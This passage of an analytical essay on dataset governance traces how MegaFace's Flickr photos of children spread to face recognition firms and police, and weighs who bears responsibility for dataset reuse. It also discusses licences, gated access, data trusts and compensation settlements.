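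4. **Timetable.** How long users have, with less time when people are at risk.
5. **Later access.** Who may still see the data, and on what conditions.
6. **Publication checks.** A requirement that authors confirm to conferences that they haven't used retired datasets.

In one hypothetical example, the curators of a dataset of six million scraped faces retire it by emailing everyone who applied to download it, asking another website to remove its copy within 30 days, and supplying a notice for that site to display. They can email the applicants only because they kept their addresses, so a curator has to prepare for a dataset's retirement before releasing it.

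The list of affected derivatives may matter most, given how people used DukeMTMC. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular datasets made from Tiny Images, remained in use after its curators withdrew it. The two datasets may not share its faults, but users have to guess unless someone who has checked tells them.

Being open about why a dataset was withdrawn can expose its curators to lawsuits, as openness in training data summaries can, so Luccioni and colleagues would let curators be less specific about legal reasons. This is reasonable if curators still tell users plainly in the report to stop using the dataset, which they can do without admitting legal fault.

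*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) found that there was still no standard process for withdrawing datasets and that curators often withdrew them without explanation. It suggests that hosting sites keep a retired dataset's page online with a prominent warning and the reasons for withdrawal. Kaggle could have done this for the stroke pictures with very little effort.

Some datasets have no one left to retire them because a grant has ended or a research team has broken up. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on datasets for testing AI, proposes that government agencies, industry bodies or public-interest groups publish lists of test datasets that people should stop using. A company might try to get a dataset listed because its own product scores badly on it, so the list's publisher would have to publish the evidence for each entry.

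## Who bears the risks when a dataset is reused, and who should?

Retiring a dataset does little for people already at risk from copies of it, so it matters who should have acted earlier. Reuse puts two groups at risk. The first is the people in the dataset, whom strangers may trace or analyse without their knowledge. The second is people who may be misidentified, watched or arrested when someone uses a system built with the data, most of whom were never in it. Usually neither group has any say in the decisions that create these risks.

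### From a family album to police cameras

In 2005 a mother in Illinois uploaded pictures of her two children to the photo-sharing site Flickr. Fourteen years later, the New York Times investigation *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology* found the pictures in MegaFace, a face recognition dataset that became the standard example of the Creative Commons loophole.

In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned Flickr, published links to about 100 million photographs and videos without notifying the users who had posted them. Yahoo's researchers wanted to help people who lacked the data that Facebook and Google had. They released links rather than pictures so that deleting a picture from Flickr would also remove it from the collection, but some researchers downloaded the pictures and passed on copies.

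A team at the University of Washington did this to create MegaFace. *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) describes how the team found 40 million faces in the collection and sorted them by person. Software converted each face into 1,024 numbers, so that pictures of the same person would get similar numbers. Within each Flickr account, it linked faces with similar numbers, then discarded doubtful matches and any group of fewer than three. This left 4.75 million faces in 672,057 groups, each meant to show one person. The number of people is probably somewhat lower, because the method assumed that nobody appeared in two accounts.

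The university invited others to test their software on MegaFace, and more than 100 organisations took part, including Google, the Chinese company SenseTime and the Russian company NtechLab. *MegaFace* (Harvey, 2021) also reports download requests from Europol, the Turkish police and the head of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police forces.

NtechLab later helped Moscow build a face recognition system. It said it would receive $3.2 million for the work, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow launches live facial biometrics surveillance network NtechLab CEO calls world's largest*. The European Union sanctioned NtechLab in *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1495* (2023), which states that Moscow's police used the system to arbitrarily detain journalists and opposition activists. For *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, Reuters reviewed more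 than 2,000 court cases and found that the city's cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

| Step | Who gained | Who was exposed | Who could have prevented harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families post pictures | Families and Flickr | Children and relatives | Flickr, by explaining what its licences allowed |
| Yahoo publishes the links | Researchers with little data | Flickr users and the people they photographed | Yahoo, by asking its users first |
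| The university sorts the faces | Its researchers and their sponsors | The people in the 672,057 groups | The university, its sponsors and the conference that published the work |
| Companies and police forces request copies | Companies that could advertise a good score | The same people | The university, by checking who was asking |
| Moscow connects its cameras | NtechLab and the city authorities | Anyone who walked past, especially protesters | NtechLab and the city authorities |

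The link between the last two steps is weak. NtechLab told the New York Times that it had deleted MegaFace after the challenge and that "the main build of our algorithm has never been trained on these images". This is plausible because entrants in the first MegaFace challenge could train on any data and used MegaFace only as a test. There is no public evidence that the software used with Moscow's cameras was trained on photos of the children in Illinois. NtechLab did at least get a public test of its software, and Harvey notes that face recognition companies often cite MegaFace in their advertising.

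The people in MegaFace were exposed regardless of what happened in Moscow. The dataset contained no names, but each picture had a number that led back to the photographer's Flickr account, and reporters used these numbers to trace many of the photographers. One of the two children, by then a college student, told them, "I wish they would have asked me first". The university stopped distributing MegaFace in 2020.

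### Five grounds for holding someone responsible

At least five kinds of organisation help to turn a dataset into a working system: the curator, the host that distributes it, the dataset user, the deployer, and the journal or conference that publishes the research. In MegaFace's case the university was both curator and host. Each ground for assigning responsibility points to these organisations in a different way:

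| Ground | Curator | Host | Dataset user | Deployer | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the risk | Sorted faces by person | Handed out copies | Built or tested a system | Used the system on people | Made the dataset known |
| Could foresee it | Commercial use, but hardly arrests in Moscow | Little, without asking users | More, since it knew its customers | Almost entirely | As much as the paper revealed |
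| Profits from it | Papers and grants | Prestige or traffic | Sales | Cheaper policing, more control | Reputation |
| Can prevent it cheaply | Before release | At each download | Before each sale | Before each use | Before accepting the paper |
| Agreed to it | Chose to release the data | Chose to distribute it | Accepted the licence | Bought the system | Chose to publish |

Responsibility for a harm is better judged by what each participant contributed than by whether the harm would have happened without them. Harvey told the New York Times that there were probably more than 200 face datasets, so NtechLab could have tested its software on a different one. If being replaceable were an excuse, nobody in a long enough chain would be responsible. The university contributed a great deal to the exposure of the people in MegaFace but, as far as anyone has shown, very little to arrests in Moscow.

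**Foresight.** The MegaFace team clearly expected commercial interest. In the introduction to their paper, Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman count the patents filed and companies founded in the field in 2016, and ask how someone would know which algorithm "is better to implement or buy". It would be much harsher to expect the team to have predicted what Moscow's police would do several years later. In 2019, after reporters published the list of companies using MegaFace, the university knew far more than it had in 2015, so it had a greater duty to act. Relying on foresight can reward people for not looking, so the test should be what a careful curator would have found out.

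Profit is a poor guide to fault, even though it seems fair that a company earning millions from a system should pay for the damage. The company may have been more careful than a researcher who earned nothing. Assigning responsibility by profit would also overlook police forces, which don't make any.

**Prevention.** Legal scholars often argue that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should be responsible for it. Suppose it would cost a curator $30,000 to remove every child from a face dataset, while each of 300 research groups would have to spend $2,000 to do the same. The curator could prevent the exposure for a twentieth of what the groups would spend in total. But the curator can't stop a police force from using a watchlist of protesters, while the force can choose not to use one. The principle is also limited as a way of assigning blame, since a burglar is still to blame even if the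 homeowner could have cheaply prevented the burglary by locking the door.

Anyone who downloaded MegaFace had to accept a University of Washington licence that gave them "full responsibility" for their use of it and required them to cover the university's costs if anyone sued over that use. Two parties can divide costs this way, but they can't sign away duties they owe to others, such as the children in Illinois, who had not agreed to anything.

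The grounds for responsibility conflict most over people with minor roles. In *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington described an intern who downloaded Diversity in Faces, IBM's dataset of a million Flickr photographs, to study how people judge face matches and whether race and gender affect their judgement. She looked at the pictures for about half an hour, found them unsuitable and didn't use them, but Microsoft later found a copy on one of its servers. She had accepted the terms, so agreement makes her responsible, but she caused almost no risk and earned nothing from the data. It would be reasonable to expect her to check what she was downloading and delete it afterwards, and little more.

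These grounds suit different purposes. Whoever can foresee a harm and prevent it with reasonable effort should do so, and those who profit should pay most of the cost of remedying any harm that occurs. Agreement can add to someone's duties but can't cancel a duty to a third party. Blaming one participant also needn't reduce another's responsibility. The university could be fully to blame for exposing children's faces, and the Moscow police fully to blame for arresting protesters.

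### "We only released the data"

Curators can argue that they published something useful and that other people decided to misuse it. Nobody blames a mapmaker when a burglar uses a street map. The argument is good when a dataset has many harmless uses and adds little to what a wrongdoer could already do.

The argument that curators only pass on what they found is much weaker for MegaFace. On Flickr, the children's pictures were scattered among millions of others. The university's team put each child's pictures in a separate folder and drew a box around each face, which made the pictures more useful for training face recognition and the children easier to study. A curator who makes data more powerful is responsible for that change, even if every picture was already public.

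A curator also chooses how to release a dataset. The university required users to accept its terms, but when the New York Times requested access in 2019, the university granted it within a minute. A university spokesman said that all uses of the database's photographs were lawful, and that Illinois's biometric privacy law applies to private companies, not to a public university. He may be right about the law, but that doesn't explain why nobody asked the families for permission.

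Participants further along the chain use the same defence. NtechLab said its software "is independently managed by the customer", according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Paid pennies to train tools of repression* (2024). The defence is even weaker for a company that sells surveillance software to a city, because the company knows its customer and can ask what the system is for.

### "We relied on the curator"

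Dataset users often say they trusted the curator to have collected the data properly. SenseTime told the New York Times that it had used MegaFace only for academic purposes, because researchers must use the same data to get comparable results. Philips said it never knew the dataset included anyone from Illinois. Amazon said the same about Diversity in Faces, according to Biometric Update's *Similar arguments to have biometric data privacy suits thrown out*.

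Researchers have to trust other people's work, and it would be wasteful for 300 groups to investigate the same dataset separately. But trust is reasonable only if the curator has promised something. Under the MegaFace licence, the university gave no warranty of any kind, including any warranty that the data did not infringe anyone's rights. A company that used MegaFace can't claim to have relied on an assurance the university expressly refused to give.

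Users could also have found out more with little effort. Reporters used location data to estimate that MegaFace might include as many as 13,000 people from Illinois. A user who opened a few folders would soon have seen photos of children. How much users should check depends on what they plan to do. A student comparing two algorithms can look at a sample and read the documentation, while a company planning to sell a product should ask for evidence of consent and do without the data if there is none.

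American courts have not settled whether reliance is a good excuse. Illinois residents sued five companies over the Diversity in Faces dataset. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces litigation means for biometric technologies* reports that the cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement and that judges ruled for Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The main reason was that the relevant events had not happened in Illinois. In the Microsoft and Amazon cases, the judges also found that the companies had not used the data to improve their own products. The plaintiffs then amended their complaint against Google, which settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. The place where a dataset was downloaded may decide a lawsuit, but it has no bearing on whether downloading it was right.

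### When research data goes into business

Universities and nonprofits often face lighter rules and less suspicion than companies, because people expect them to produce knowledge that everyone can use. Companies can benefit from this by using data they would have had more trouble collecting themselves. Samsung, Google and Intel were among the sponsors of MegaFace. The makers of commercial image generators likewise used LAION-5B, the work of two nonprofits, although its curators had advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation, as Hong and colleagues point out.

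In his article for Princeton CITP, Arvind Narayanan says that many companies get around a dataset's research-only licence by downloading a model that someone else trained on the data for research. These companies can then say that they never used the pictures directly.

Data can also move from companies to governments. *Munich Security Conference*, an analysis by Harvey's project Exposing.ai, reports that China's National University of Defense Technology used face datasets from Microsoft and Duke University in research. This shows why "non-commercial" is a poor restriction on face data. A military university or a secret police force could comply with it, but a small company that makes software for blind people could not. Curators should instead restrict harmful purposes, such as identifying strangers, regardless of who funds the work.

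The simplest remedy would be to end the special treatment of research when the research ends. A company that wants to sell a product based on a university's dataset, or on a model trained on it, would have to meet the same standards as if it had collected the data itself. Companies could object that this would drive them back to their own secret datasets. Some might prefer that, but they would need permission for those too, and they could still use shared data for research.

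### Better served or more closely watched?

Systems often work less well for people who rarely appear in the training data. Face recognition makes more mistakes with children, for example, and MegaFace's curators valued Flickr because it had many pictures of them. IBM made Diversity in Faces because face recognition was less accurate for women and people with darker skin. The people added to such datasets may be recognised more accurately, which can help or harm them.

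Staying out of a dataset offers people little protection from the mistakes of systems trained on it. Xiang (2022), in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, therefore distinguishes between being "unseen" by a system and being "mis-seen" by it, and observes that police have used face recognition on Black Americans even though it is less reliable for them. In 2019, police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, because of a false match. He spent ten days in jail and paid nearly $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed.

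But greater accuracy helps people only if the system has a good purpose. Suppose 100,000 members of a minority walk past a city's cameras, and 20 of them are on a police watchlist. The company adds thousands of their faces to its training data, and the system improves as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist it recognises | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Other people it wrongly flags | 100 | 10 |

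The police stop 90 fewer strangers and find nine more of the 20 people they are looking for. Both changes are welcome if the 20 are suspected of violent crimes, but only the first is welcome if they organised a peaceful protest. A study that measured only accuracy would report the same improvement in both cases.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that NtechLab and Tevian, two companies that supplied Moscow's surveillance system, used a website for small online jobs to recruit people to send in pictures of their faces. One task asked for people of "Afro, Latino [or] Asian" heritage and paid $0.50 for five photographs. Workers were told little about the purpose. One man in India who had done tasks for NtechLab was worried to learn that his work might have contributed to political surveillance. The companies may have made their software fairer in a narrow sense, but they did so by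 getting poorly paid workers to help build something the workers might have refused to support.

Xiang suggests that the law could protect people from being disproportionately mis-seen. Such a right would make the deployer responsible for showing that a system works for everyone it is used on. But deployers could comply by collecting more images of minorities' faces, so the right would need limits on how they obtain the data. She also considers having a trusted third party collect it.

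A curator should first decide whether anyone should use the system at all. Searching a crowd for protesters is unacceptable however diverse the training data is. But a car that fails to detect a wheelchair user is dangerous, so Marta's father has good reason to want people like him in its training data. Detecting people doesn't require identifying them, so the curator can forbid any attempt to do so.

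### The case for open release

If restrictions eliminated shared datasets, the largest companies would keep their own, and everyone else would have to buy from them or give up. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman list a private Google dataset with more than 200 million photographs of eight million people. No university could match that, but algorithms trained on the shared MegaFace dataset achieved results comparable to some trained on large private ones.

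Open data also lets outsiders test what companies claim. The best face recognition systems scored only about 75% in two tests with a million faces, and others did much worse, although earlier tests on small datasets had made the problem appear solved. A city considering buying such a system would want to know these results. Researchers also use pictures of people to describe images for blind users and to measure bias in films and television, as *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* points out. Curators had withdrawn 11 of the 14 datasets it examined, which left honest researchers with fewer datasets to use.

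This is a strong argument, but equal access to data also helps a small surveillance company catch up with Google. An organisation could instead keep the pictures on its own computers, run other people's software on them and publish the scores, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology does for face recognition. That would preserve most of MegaFace's value as a test without handing out the pictures. It wouldn't help small groups that need training data. For them, datasets collected with permission are the better answer, even if they are smaller.

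### Licences, gates and stewards

A licence that restricts use is easy to write and makes the curator's wishes clear to honest users. It probably also has some effect on large companies, whose lawyers read licences. With MegaFace, however, the university could end someone's access but couldn't remove a copy from their computer. The people in the pictures were not parties to the licence, so they probably couldn't enforce it. A better licence would forbid specific uses, apply to models trained on the data and give the people pictured a right to enforce it, though it would still do little against a foreign police force.

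Gated access means that someone checks each request before releasing the data, as IBM did with Diversity in Faces. Applicants filled in a questionnaire and agreed to non-commercial research use, and a researcher confirmed that each request had a legitimate research purpose before sending a link. Even so, a contractor working for Microsoft got a copy while planning how to evaluate face recognition technology that the company was thinking of buying. He decided that the pictures were unsuitable. Microsoft could not later establish whether or where he had stored them.

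The gate at least gave IBM a list of names to contact. Under a stricter one, applicants would submit a project plan, which the curator would check with their employer, and would have to prove that they had deleted the data. This is practical for a dataset like MegaFace, since checking 300 research groups for half an hour each would take 150 hours. Checking the 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets is impractical because, even at five minutes each, it would take about 90 years of full-time work, though many downloads are probably repeats. A curator who can't check who is using a dataset should therefore be more careful about what goes into it.

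Curators who control access to a dataset can also exclude their critics. Shared stewardship could reduce this problem by letting an institution that didn't make the dataset decide who gets access. Narayanan proposed that the National AI Research Resource, a planned US computing service for academics, do this for the datasets it hosts. It would write standard licences, review proposed projects and give people a way to report abuses. It would review requests to release a derivative dataset or a trained model especially closely, because that amounts to publishing the data again. The proposal addresses several failures that Peng and colleagues documented, but it is only a plan and doesn't show that the approach works. It also wouldn't cover datasets hosted elsewhere.

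### Who gets paid

The largest payment so far is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay authors and publishers after using pirated copies of their books for training. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them. The judge rejected objections that the payout was too small and the lawyers were overpaid, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

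This shows that large-scale compensation is possible when lawyers can identify the owners and the owners have a strong legal claim. But an earlier judge in the case had found that training on copyrighted books was not illegal and that Anthropic had done wrong by acquiring the books from pirate websites, so the compensation isn't payment for permission to train. A company could avoid a similar bill by buying copies, without asking any author for permission to train on them.

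The money also went only to rights holders. Suppose one of the books was Marta's memoir about her father's illness. She and her publisher would share about $3,000, but her father, whose symptoms and marriage the book describes, would receive nothing, and the model would stay in use.

Data subjects have done much worse in court, so someone who wrote a caption may have a stronger claim than the person in the picture. Illinois law allows $1,000 for each use of someone's biometric data without consent, or $5,000 if the use was reckless, according to a law professor quoted by the New York Times. At the lower rate, a company that used the faces of 13,000 people from Illinois once each would owe $13 million. But in the Diversity in Faces cases, judges ruled for the companies or the parties settled privately.

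Payment after the fact works best for people who can be identified from a record. It does nothing for a protester in Moscow who is harmed by a system trained on a dataset she was never in. She would need a claim against whoever built or used the system, and a court willing to hear it.

### Data trusts and control over the model

A data trust is an organisation that manages data for the people who contributed it, under rules they have accepted. In their paper on creative work, Perry and colleagues describe a working example, the TRANSFER Data Trust, which artists formed after a gallery closed in 2023. Each studio keeps its own files, with backup copies on other members' computers, so no single company holds everything. Members can withdraw their work, and they vote every quarter on who looks after the system. The trust shares out a commission on sales each year.

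The Choral Data Trust, a project with 15 British choirs, is another example. Both trusts depend on contributors who know they are contributing and can talk to each other. The people in MegaFace did not know they were in it and could not talk to each other. Trusts also need someone to run them, and Perry and colleagues warn that unpaid work tends to fall to whoever can afford to do it, and that person may not represent the other contributors.

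Trusts usually lose control once training begins, as the choirs did. Perry and colleagues divide governance into three layers: storage (who holds the files), circulation (on what terms others may use them) and learning (who may train a model and decide what happens to it). Creative communities have gained real control over only storage and circulation. TRANSFER's members, for example, cannot withdraw their work from a model.

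Perry and colleagues conclude that communities should govern the model too. Companies' use of trained models to get around research licences supports this, because limits on the pictures achieve little if the model can be shared freely. A choir could insist that its partner train the model on a computer the choir controls, ask members to vote before anyone adapts it, and delete it when the exhibition closes. It would need to put these terms in the contract before handing over any recordings, while it still has something the partner wants.

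Collective control over how a model is used becomes much harder for its contributors as models grow. Developers often combine or adapt several models, which may make it unclear whose work the result depends on. Small groups may not be able to afford the computing power that large models need. If millions of people contributed to a general-purpose model, giving each a veto would stop all use of it. A majority vote could instead approve a use that endangers a minority. Someone could also use the model's output to train another model outside the group's control.

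Giving contributors control over the model is therefore most promising when they are a small group with a specific purpose. When a large model is built from strangers' data, the developer has to exercise that control on their behalf, and a regulator or court must be able to hold the developer accountable to them. The developer loses most of that control once anyone can download the model, so contributors should know before training whether the developer plans to release it that way.
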